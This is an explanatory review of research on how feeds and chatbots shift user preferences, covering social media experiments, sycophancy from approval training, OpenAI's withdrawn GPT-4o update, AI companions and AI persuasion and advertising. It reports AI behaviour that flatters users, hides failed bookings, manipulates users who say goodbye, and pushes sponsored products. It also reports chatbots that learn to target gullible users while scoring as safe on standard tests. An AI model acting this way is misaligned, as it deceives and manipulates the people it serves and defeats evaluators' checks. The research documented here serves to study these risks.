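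Allcott and colleagues separately gave some participants a tool for setting daily time limits, which took effect the next day and which users mostly could not override immediately. Nobody paid them to use it, yet 78 per cent set limits that constrained their use and kept them to the end. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. People who restrict their future use this way presumably expect that they will later want to use more than they now think they should.

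Allcott and colleagues used the two treatments together to estimate that people would use the apps 48 minutes (31 per cent) less per day if they had no trouble with self-control. This is more than double the effect of the limits because each extra hour of use today also strengthens the habit that leads to use tomorrow. The estimate comes from an economic model and depends on assumptions such as how quickly habits decay.

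Participants also varied widely around the average. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems add less than ten minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. They caution that the participants were volunteers, that the surveys guided them through setting their limits, and that short video has since become far more popular. Because the experiment measured the use of whole apps, including browsers, it also can't separate the effect of ranking from that of everything else people do on their phones, such as reading the news.

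### What simulated users can show

None of this evidence shows a system learning to change people to increase later engagement. Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh looked for that behaviour in a simulated recommender of political content. They trained it to maximise long-term engagement using Q-learning, which Krueger and colleagues had also used in their small games. The recommender consistently learned to polarise its simulated users with early recommendations, because the users then engaged more reliably with later recommendations that suited their new views. Evans and Kasirzadeh call this user tampering.

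The simulation supports one step in Russell's argument about click-maximising algorithms by showing that a simple learning method can find the strategy he described without anyone programming it in. It can't show that recommendations polarise real people, because Evans and Kasirzadeh wrote the rule for how their simulated users changed.

A different rule gives a more reassuring result. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model users who click less when they find their opinions have drifted. Suppose a single user in this model has an original opinion of 0, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the platform always recommends content at 1. Each time she clicks, her new opinion is a weighted average of her original opinion (weight 0.4), her current one (0.3) and the recommendation (0.3). If she always clicks, she settles at about 0.43. If she then stops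 clicking, the recommendation drops out of the average, and her opinion falls to 0.18, then 0.08, and eventually back to 0.

Such a user can protect her opinions by ignoring recommendations, but only because the model keeps pulling her opinions back to where they started. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh justify this pull by citing hedonic adaptation, the psychological theory that people return to a baseline after temporary changes. Their simulations use no data on people, so they can't show how strong the pull is, or whether years of recommendations would move the baseline.

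### Experiments on political attitudes

Field experiments have mostly measured political attitudes, which are only partly preferences. How someone ranks policy priorities is a stated preference, but her view of a criminal investigation also depends on what she believes happened.

The largest of these experiments took place during the 2020 US election. Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, switched random samples of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for up to three months. The study included more than 20,000 people on each platform. The users who were switched spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or on affective polarization, which is hostility toward the other party. Milli and colleagues note that such a design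 can't capture effects that ranking has on everyone at once, such as encouraging people to write more of the kinds of posts it rewards.

Studies cited by Milli and colleagues found that viewers often reached extremist YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. Many may therefore have been looking for such material already, rather than being led to it by recommendations, as was commonly feared. Naijia Liu and colleagues tested directly whether recommendations change political opinions, in four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. They built a site that resembled YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos, and tilted the recommendations toward one political side, which had little effect on participants' policy attitudes. The exposure was brief, however, so the experiments can't rule out a slow change over months or years.

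Gauthier and colleagues did find an effect in their experiment on X. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76 per cent had used the ranked feed and 24 per cent the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning the ranking on as well as off.

Among the roughly 1,200 people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one became 0.14 standard deviations more engaged and moved 0.12 standard deviations toward conservative positions on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. For example, 25 per cent of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Partisanship and affective polarization did not change.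 Among people who started on the ranked feed, turning it off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed showed more posts by conservative activists, and people who switched to it were more likely to follow such accounts. Once someone follows an account, its posts also appear in their chronological feed. After the experiment, people who had switched to the ranked feed had 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had not. If this explanation is right, people who turn ranking off keep following the accounts it led them to, so the null result from Facebook and Instagram doesn't show that ranking has no effect.

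The raw figures fit this explanation. Among people who stayed on the chronological feed, 33 per cent had an unfavourable view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The share was 41 per cent both among those who switched to the ranked feed and among those who had used it all along, so seven weeks seem to have been enough to close the gap. But people who choose the chronological feed tend to be older and better educated, and they may differ in ways that no survey measured, such as how much they want to control what they see. These differences could explain part of the asymmetry. Participants also answered the final survey while still on their assigned feeds, so the claim that the change outlasts the exposure is an inference from the accounts participants followed and from the finding that switching off the ranked feed reversed nothing.

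The experiment also doesn't show that the ranking system gained by changing anyone's politics. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as posts in the chronological one, so the system may have promoted popular posts and shifted attitudes as a side effect. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the effects may also depend on the platform owner's preferences. Either way, the experiment found a preference shift, at least in people's stated policy priorities, but it is not evidence of user tampering.

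### Good matches and users who push back

Recommendations also help people find things they value. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) modelled the choices of two million Netflix users among about 7,000 titles. They estimate that engagement would fall by 4 per cent if Netflix went back to the kind of recommender it used a decade ago, by 12 per cent if it recommended the most popular titles, and by 16 per cent if it recommended titles at random.

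They also asked why people who are recommended a title are more likely to watch it than an average user who isn't. About 51 per cent of the difference arises because the system recommends titles to people who would probably have watched them anyway, and another 42 per cent because these people respond more strongly to the recommendation than others would. Only 7 per cent comes from the effect a recommendation would have on any user. If the system worked mainly by getting people to watch titles regardless of their tastes, that last share should be much larger.

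Most of the researchers worked for Netflix, and they decline to make precise claims about how much users gain. They measure engagement, which can rise even when users are worse off. Their model also infers each person's tastes from what she has already watched, some of which the system recommended. A good recommendation may therefore match a taste that earlier recommendations helped to form.

People can overuse social media and still benefit from it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems on social media cost users in the United States about $20 billion a year. Estimates of what users gain from a single platform, beyond what they pay, range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year. When participants cut their use, their overall wellbeing improved by at most 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because they concentrated better, and their happiness and depression did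 not change significantly.

People also resist the influence of their feeds. A quarter of the participants in the X experiment had rejected the default feed before the experiment began, and most of the people who received the time-limit tool used it. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 users, 32 of whom had deliberately engaged with content, or avoided it, to influence what other people would see. Others do the same to tailor their own feeds.

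It is less clear whether people return to a baseline once an influence stops. The people Allcott and colleagues paid to cut down mostly returned to their old level of use within six weeks, but the apps were still on their phones. On X, attitudes did not revert after seven weeks without ranking. If the feed changed whom a person follows, removing the ranking does not restore the surroundings in which she formed her earlier views.

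Users who resist a recommender can also help the company that runs it. Fedorova and colleagues show in a formal model that when a group of users deliberately boosts content the recommender neglects, recommendations can improve for people who like that content. The group's extra clicks also count as engagement, so a company that maximises engagement gains from them. If a woman likes and replies to more jazz posts than she wants to read so that her feed will keep showing them, the log of her activity overstates how much jazz she wants.

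## Chatbots trained on approval and the attachment they create

The company behind a feed has to infer what people like from their clicks, but a chatbot's developer can ask paid raters or users to judge its answers. These ratings are stated preferences, but they don't necessarily avoid the problem of the party guest who can't stop eating crisps. A rating records only that someone approved of an answer just after reading it, not their reason for approving.

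Suppose a man describes a quarrel with his sister and asks a chatbot whether he was right to stop speaking to her. The chatbot can agree with him or point out that she had a case. If raters prefer agreement slightly more often than not, training on their ratings (RLHF) makes agreement more likely in all such conversations, even when the sister was right. The result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) considers it unclear how much sycophancy comes from this training and how much from the text that models learn from beforehand.

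### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that during reinforcement learning the company scores each answer on several weighted signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

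A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the user signal scores the flattering answer 2 points above the candid one. If the weights are 80 and 20 per cent, the candid answer scores higher by 0.4 points. If they are 60 and 40 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.2. A fairly small change in the weights can therefore reverse what the model learns, even if nobody intends it.

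User approval also helped the update pass its review. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried it and liked it. Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well. It completed the release on Friday 25 April. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the update. According to The Decoder's summary of that statement, OpenAI had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

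This is a company's early assessment of its own mistake. It lists several possible causes, including changes to the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and reports no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs signal. The people who disliked the update also may not be the same people who liked it in the test. So the episode is consistent with the argument about ratings but doesn't prove it. It does show that an A/B test can miss a fault that users tend to like.

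### Training on simulated users

To test how far this kind of training could go, Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been through safety training and mostly behaved well. Other language models simulated the users and rated its answers. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, trained the chatbot toward those with good ratings and away from those with bad ratings, and used the new version in the next round. In each of four settings, they designed the simulated users so that some harmful behaviour would earn good ratings.

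| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Supporting a user's wish to do something harmful | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip | Concealing that the booking tool had failed | Claim that the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | The user taking the action and enjoying it at first | Leave out the risks so that the user would go ahead |
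| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. This surprised the researchers, because under their method new behaviour arises only through random variation in the chatbot's answers. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has more than three times as many parameters as the first chatbot.

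The third setting comes closest to changing what a person wants. Its users arrive undecided, and they give the chatbot better ratings if it tips them toward the harmful option. In the therapy and political settings, users already have a desire or an opinion, which the chatbot endorses. The case of Bob and the conspiracy content had the same structure as the third setting. Williams and colleagues admit that this setting is unrealistic, since every simulated user who takes the risk enjoys it.

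They then made the therapy setting more realistic by assuming that most people would rate bad advice badly. Only a minority of users were "gameable", meaning that a chatbot could get good ratings from them by harmful means. The background information on these users implied that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, while the information on the others implied that they made their own decisions. Even when just 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and give everyone else sound advice. This happened even without any mention of gullibility in the background information. Training encourages this kind of personalisation because treating the two groups differently earns the most reward. Paid raters are harder to target because the model usually has no information about the individual who will judge its answer.

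A company that looked at average behaviour would probably miss the problem. The most harmful models often scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and when 2 per cent of users were gameable, there was no difference in scores.

Neither remedy that Williams and colleagues tried worked well. They first mixed ordinary safety data into the training. Even when this made up 75 per cent of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the models' scores on the standard tests, so they looked safer than they were. The researchers then had another language model read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, though none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned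 to talk users out of booking instead, which the filtering model was worse at recognising.

The experiment used simulated users, so it can't show how many real users are gameable or whether they would respond in the same way. Williams and colleagues argue that even a tiny minority of gameable users would be enough to cause the problem. They also cite work by Wen and others, in which training on human ratings taught models to convince real raters that wrong answers were right. Training models to plan as many as ten steps ahead was unstable and produced no more harm than training over one or two. The experiment therefore didn't test the slower kinds of influence that a long optimisation horizon could reward.

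### What agreement does to the person who gets it

Real people do reward chatbots for agreeing with them, and that agreement affects what they are willing to do. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first compared 11 language models with human advisers. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, all from posters the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases. When given statements describing harmful or dishonest acts, the models endorsed the act in 47 per cent of the answers that took a clear position.

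Stanford University (2026) reports that, across general advice questions and the Reddit posts, the models endorsed users 49 per cent more often than people did. This must mean percentage points, because the Reddit posts were selected so that the human rate was zero. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute described in writing and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise,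 put things right or change their behaviour. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the model more, and rated their likelihood of returning to it with similar questions 0.6 points, or 13 per cent, higher.

The written disputes had larger effects on how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends. A warm, informal reply influenced both to the same degree as a neutral one with the same content. Telling people that a human had written the reply made them trust it more but didn't change how strongly it influenced them, so labelling a flattering answer as AI-generated probably offers little protection.

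A lower willingness to apologise is a preference shift, at least in what people say they want, although some of it surely comes from a changed belief about who was at fault. The finding about return visits is harder to interpret. According to the 2025 preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, the researchers told one version of the live chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few people would want to return to the second, so the 13 per cent may measure how much people dislike being told off as well as how much they like flattery. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. They also measured only the intention to return after a single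 conversation, and did not record whether participants came back.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs that a conversation could leave the user less in control of her own beliefs, judgements or actions. In some, Claude gave definitive moral verdicts on people in the user's life. In others, it wrote complete personal messages on matters that depended on the user's own values, and users appeared to send them word for word. Severe cases of all kinds made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The rate was substantially higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and it rose over time.

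Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more of this potential for disempowerment. Training a chatbot on those ratings would reward it for making people's decisions for them. The correlation also has an innocent explanation. Someone who asks for a finished message and gets one has good reason to give it a thumbs-up, and people have always asked friends to help with difficult letters. Sharma and colleagues say only that the ratings may point to a tension between people's short-term preferences and their long-term control over their lives. Severe cases are rare, but a service with ten million conversations a day could still have thousands of them daily.

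### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ordinary ChatGPT accounts with no transition period (Willison, 2025). Many users were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, in which a user wrote that GPT-4o "wasn't just a tool for me" and had helped with anxiety and depression. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reports that people had treated the older models as therapists, friends and romantic partners.

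Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. He admitted in a post that OpenAI had "underestimated" how much people cared about some of GPT-4o's qualities, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways" (Tom's Guide, *ChatGPT-4o is coming back after massive GPT-5 backlash*, 2025). He later called the attachment "different and stronger" than people's attachment to earlier technology (ITPro, *OpenAI thought it hit a home run with GPT-5*). The protests resumed when OpenAI moved to retire the model in February 2026. During a live podcast with Altman, thousands of messages about GPT-4o arrived in the chat (Fortune, 2026).

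People wanted sympathetic conversation long before OpenAI existed, and a friend or a rival company's chatbot can provide it. But only OpenAI could satisfy a want for GPT-4o in particular. The company created that want, withdrew the model, and then, from August, made people pay for access to it. This need not be sinister. People also miss cancelled magazines, and Altman acknowledged that some users simply depended on the old models in their work.

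In *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models*, Naito (2025) collected 150 posts in Japanese and English from 8 and 9 August and found that users often described the model as a trusted partner or an AI boyfriend. The posts show that such attachments exist, but not how common they are, since people who didn't mind the change had little reason to post. They also don't show that sycophancy caused the attachments. OpenAI had already withdrawn the most flattering version in April, so the model people wanted back was the more restrained one, and they may have missed its warmth more than its tendency to agree with them.

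### Wanting a chatbot and liking it

Attachment usually deepens in good relationships too, so it isn't a warning sign by itself. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured both liking and wanting, which psychologists distinguish. Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the desire to seek it out or continue it. The two normally go together, but in addiction people can want something more while liking it less.

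Kirk and colleagues identified a pattern of internal activity in Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, that accompanies relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, simulating emotion and sharing supposed experiences of its own. By adding or subtracting this pattern, they could set the behaviour anywhere from strongly relationship-seeking (+1) to cold and formal (−1). They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings. Participants talked to their model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether participants discussed personal topics or politics, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations.

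After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Slightly more than half of this narrowing came from higher ratings for the cold versions, and the rest from lower ratings for the relationship-seeking ones. People never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful. A company that collects ratings after a single conversation would therefore measure an engagement advantage nearly three times as large as the one that remains after a month.

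Wanting moved in the opposite direction. People who used relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this difference grew over the month. By the end, they were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Meanwhile, they felt less and less understood, and this decline was steeper with the relationship-seeking versions than with the cold ones. The relationship-seeking versions also moved people's view of the AI 14 points along a scale from tool to friend.

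By the end of the month, people who had used the relationship-seeking and cold versions were equally lonely, depressed and anxious, as far as the researchers could detect. The differences were 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health and 0.04 for social health. People who had discussed personal topics scored slightly worse on emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations, than those who had discussed politics. Memory of past conversations made little difference to most outcomes. A month with the relationship-seeking version increased people's wish for AI company without measurably improving or harming their wellbeing.

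Some of the evidence on wanting is weaker than these averages suggest. Sadness at the end of conversations rose in every group, mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues also let people choose whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to their model, and 44 per cent did, but people with relationship-seeking versions were no more likely to do so on average than people with cold ones. Individual trends showed 23 per cent of participants wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, and 45 per cent wanting and liking it more. Chance variation would put some people in every category, so comparing the groups is more informative. For every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, one more person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. If they also discussed personal topics, it was one more in every 11.

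The effects peaked at the moderate setting of +0.5, and the most effusive version put people off. Kirk and colleagues also had a language model score the behaviour of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Relationship-seeking rose by almost 1 point a year on a ten-point scale, and the median 2025 model corresponded to a setting of about +0.3. They suggest that it may have risen because developers rely on ratings from single conversations. The 11-point advantage in the first conversation makes this explanation plausible, but they did not test it.

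Some companion apps pressure users to stay when they say goodbye. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues had a GPT model pose as a human user of six companion apps, exchange four rounds of messages with the companion, and then say goodbye. They collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app and identified six manipulative tactics. For example, the companion implied that being abandoned would hurt it, pressed the user with questions, or ignored the goodbye. An audit with a simulated user can't show whether such replies keep real people talking. It also can't show whether a company wrote this behaviour into the app or the app learned it from what kept earlier users online.

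### Whether lonely people seek chatbots out

Heavy users of chatbots tend to be lonelier, but they may use chatbots heavily because they are lonely. A four-week trial by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), shows how hard it is to tell which causes the other. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged nearly 28.

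In a month-long study by Fang and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT for longer ended up lonelier, socialised less with other people and depended more on the chatbot emotionally, even after the researchers adjusted for how people had scored at the start. But the researchers didn't assign how long people used ChatGPT, so longer use may not have caused these outcomes. For example, a man whose girlfriend leaves him in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more, and adjusting for how he felt at the start can't account for that.

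The first version of the paper also reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users, once the analysis adjusted for time spent. But the engaging voice increased that time, to 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Comparing people who spent equal time therefore loses some of the benefit of randomisation, because a person who talks to a voice for six minutes may differ from one who types for six. In a later revision, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The link between heavy use and poor outcomes remains, but loneliness could explain it.

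Cheng and colleagues' main findings on agreement and Kirk and colleagues' on relationship-seeking come from experiments with random assignment. Lonely people were equally likely to end up in each group, so loneliness can't explain those findings. When people in the month-long trial came to want more AI companionship after a friendlier chatbot than after a colder one, the chatbot's manner had changed what they said they wanted. Loneliness could still help explain the posts about GPT-4o and the approval ratings in the Claude conversations, because those people chose their own chatbot and how to use it.

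Neither month-long trial included a group without a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly across the groups in Fang and colleagues' trial, which they note could be due to the holidays or the season. Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial in which 1,506 people had one conversation and returned a month later. They were half as likely to say goodbye to the model as people who had used one for a month, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two trials, so something other than the month of use could explain the difference. To measure the effect of chatbot use itself, researchers could randomly assign some people to use no chatbot, or pay regular users to cut down, as Allcott and colleagues did with social media. They could also let participants keep using the chatbot after a trial and record who does, to test whether a stated wish for AI companionship leads to more use.

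The two explanations can both be true. In the year before Kirk and colleagues' trial, a third of the participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, and heavy AI users were far more likely to have done so. If lonely people do seek out chatbots, they will be the most exposed to any effects chatbots have. They will also supply a large share of the ratings on personal conversations, and a model trained on those ratings could learn to treat lonely people differently from everyone else, as happened with the simulated users.

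## Persuasion and advertising by conversational AI

Training a chatbot on approval pushes it to say what its users already like to hear. When a chatbot is used to persuade, someone decides in advance what the user should come to believe, support or buy, and the chatbot argues for it.

Persuasion can change what a person wants by changing what they believe. The man who wanted cherry pie, for example, stopped wanting it when he heard about an allergy. If the news had been false, he would have given up the pie for no good reason. A preference changed this way is only as well founded as the claims that changed it.

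Most experiments on persuasion measure agreement with political statements, which depends on both what people want and what they think a policy would do. A few measure choices instead, such as which book people pick or how much they give to charity.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by nearly 12 points compared with a control group. Conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained.

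In these experiments, telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best of the eight strategies the researchers tried. It had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model information about the participant mattered less, adding under half a point on average, though many people fear that AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments to each listener.

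The researchers also optimised models directly for persuasion. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's views. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger commercial model. Unlike the suggestions of a recommender scored on clicks, the chatbot's replies were chosen to change the listener's views.

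In fact-checks across all the experiments, 81 per cent of the models' claims were rated accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to rely on facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's views by about 16 points and that 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

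The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it became no more persuasive. A model pressed for more facts may run out of true ones. Whatever the cause, the listener may end up supporting a policy for reasons that are partly false.

### Against debaters and professional fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with competitive debaters and people who persuade for a living. Participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text with a human or an AI, without being told which. The better human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues.

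| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues sent a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of entrants in a persuasion tournament | About three hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 |
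| AI | Told to provide information | About 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held it to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were wrong.

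The AI's advantage came from volume, which suggests that it mostly changed people's beliefs about the facts rather than what they cared about. In a separate experiment, AI also changed what people did. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21.

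Both effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered the questions about policy, most of whom had taken part about ten months earlier, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. People from the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and by then neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

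By Bowles's test, a changed preference should carry over into different situations, but the extra generosity disappeared even when people faced nearly the same situation again. The AI had probably talked people into giving without making them care more about the charity. Still, these results follow a single conversation, or a few on different subjects, and a provider's AI can talk to users every day. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effects.

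It is also uncertain how much of this would happen outside a study. The policy conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants were paid. Amieur, Roussillon and Goga write in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* that the effectiveness of AI persuasion in real settings is largely underexplored.

### Steering a purchase

People already ask chatbots what to buy, so advertisers don't need to persuade them to start a conversation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose one book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Some used a search engine and others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly labelled a fifth of the results as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better suited to the reader than the others.

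| How sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book (%) | Detection score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4 | 2.9 |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8 | 3.6 |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2 | 17.9 |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5 | 35.1 |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7 | 9.5 |

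The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias scores zero. Moving from search to chat had little effect on choices by itself, but instructing the chatbot to persuade changed them. Labels made no statistically significant difference.

Participants were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot attached warnings to the alternatives or described them flatly. Praise for the sponsored book, which the chatbots nearly always gave, was a weaker predictor. These are correlations, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation. If the tactics did influence choices, a shopper could check everything the chatbot said about the book she bought and still not notice that its descriptions of the other books had swayed her.

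Nobody in this experiment had read the books, so their choices rested mostly on beliefs about which one they would enjoy. To see how much people valued their choice, Salvi and colleagues offered them $1 instead. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. The researchers conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. That seems too strong, since most people in every group preferred a dollar to the book they had just picked. The result fits equally well with the chatbots replacing one weak preference with another.

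After the researchers explained the experiment and identified the sponsored books, the share of people who kept a sponsored book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept one at first. Most kept their book even after learning that an advertiser could have paid to influence their choice. But they still hadn't read it, and the experiment can't show whether they would have liked it less than the one they might have chosen otherwise.

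### Advertisements inside an answer

In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) put ads into everyday chatbot tasks other than shopping, such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. Their system inferred each user's interests and personality from the conversation, picked a product related to the topic, and told the chatbot to work it into the answer. They randomly assigned 179 people to a chatbot with no ads, with hidden ads, or with ads and a "Sponsored" link. Each chatbot ran on either GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5.

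Most people who received ads noticed brand names, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link said they hadn't noticed it, and only four people clicked on it. About 18 asked the chatbot about the advertising, and one of them complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise.

People rated GPT-4o with hidden ads as more helpful and credible than GPT-4o without ads. Some had mistaken the product links for references. Ratings were lower when the ads had a "Sponsored" link. Each version had only about 30 users, so the size of these differences is uncertain, but the pattern suggests that a company that judges its ads by user ratings could mistake hidden advertising for an improvement.

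Participants didn't have to choose between products, so the experiment can't show that the ads changed what they would buy. The researchers recorded ratings, what people said had influenced them, and their questions to the chatbot, including questions from 27 people about an advertised product. Two of the researchers later wrote in Inside Retail that the ads "influenced people's choices about products", which is a stronger claim than these measures support.

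Their article also describes companies' approaches to chatbot advertising as of spring 2026. Microsoft had run ads in its chatbot since 2023, and Google had experimented with them. Meta was using people's conversations with its AI tools to target ads on Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI was introducing ads in ChatGPT but said they would not alter the chatbot's replies. Anthropic used its refusal to run ads as a selling point in a commercial that read "Ads are coming to A.I. But not to Claude", according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *prompt response* (2026).

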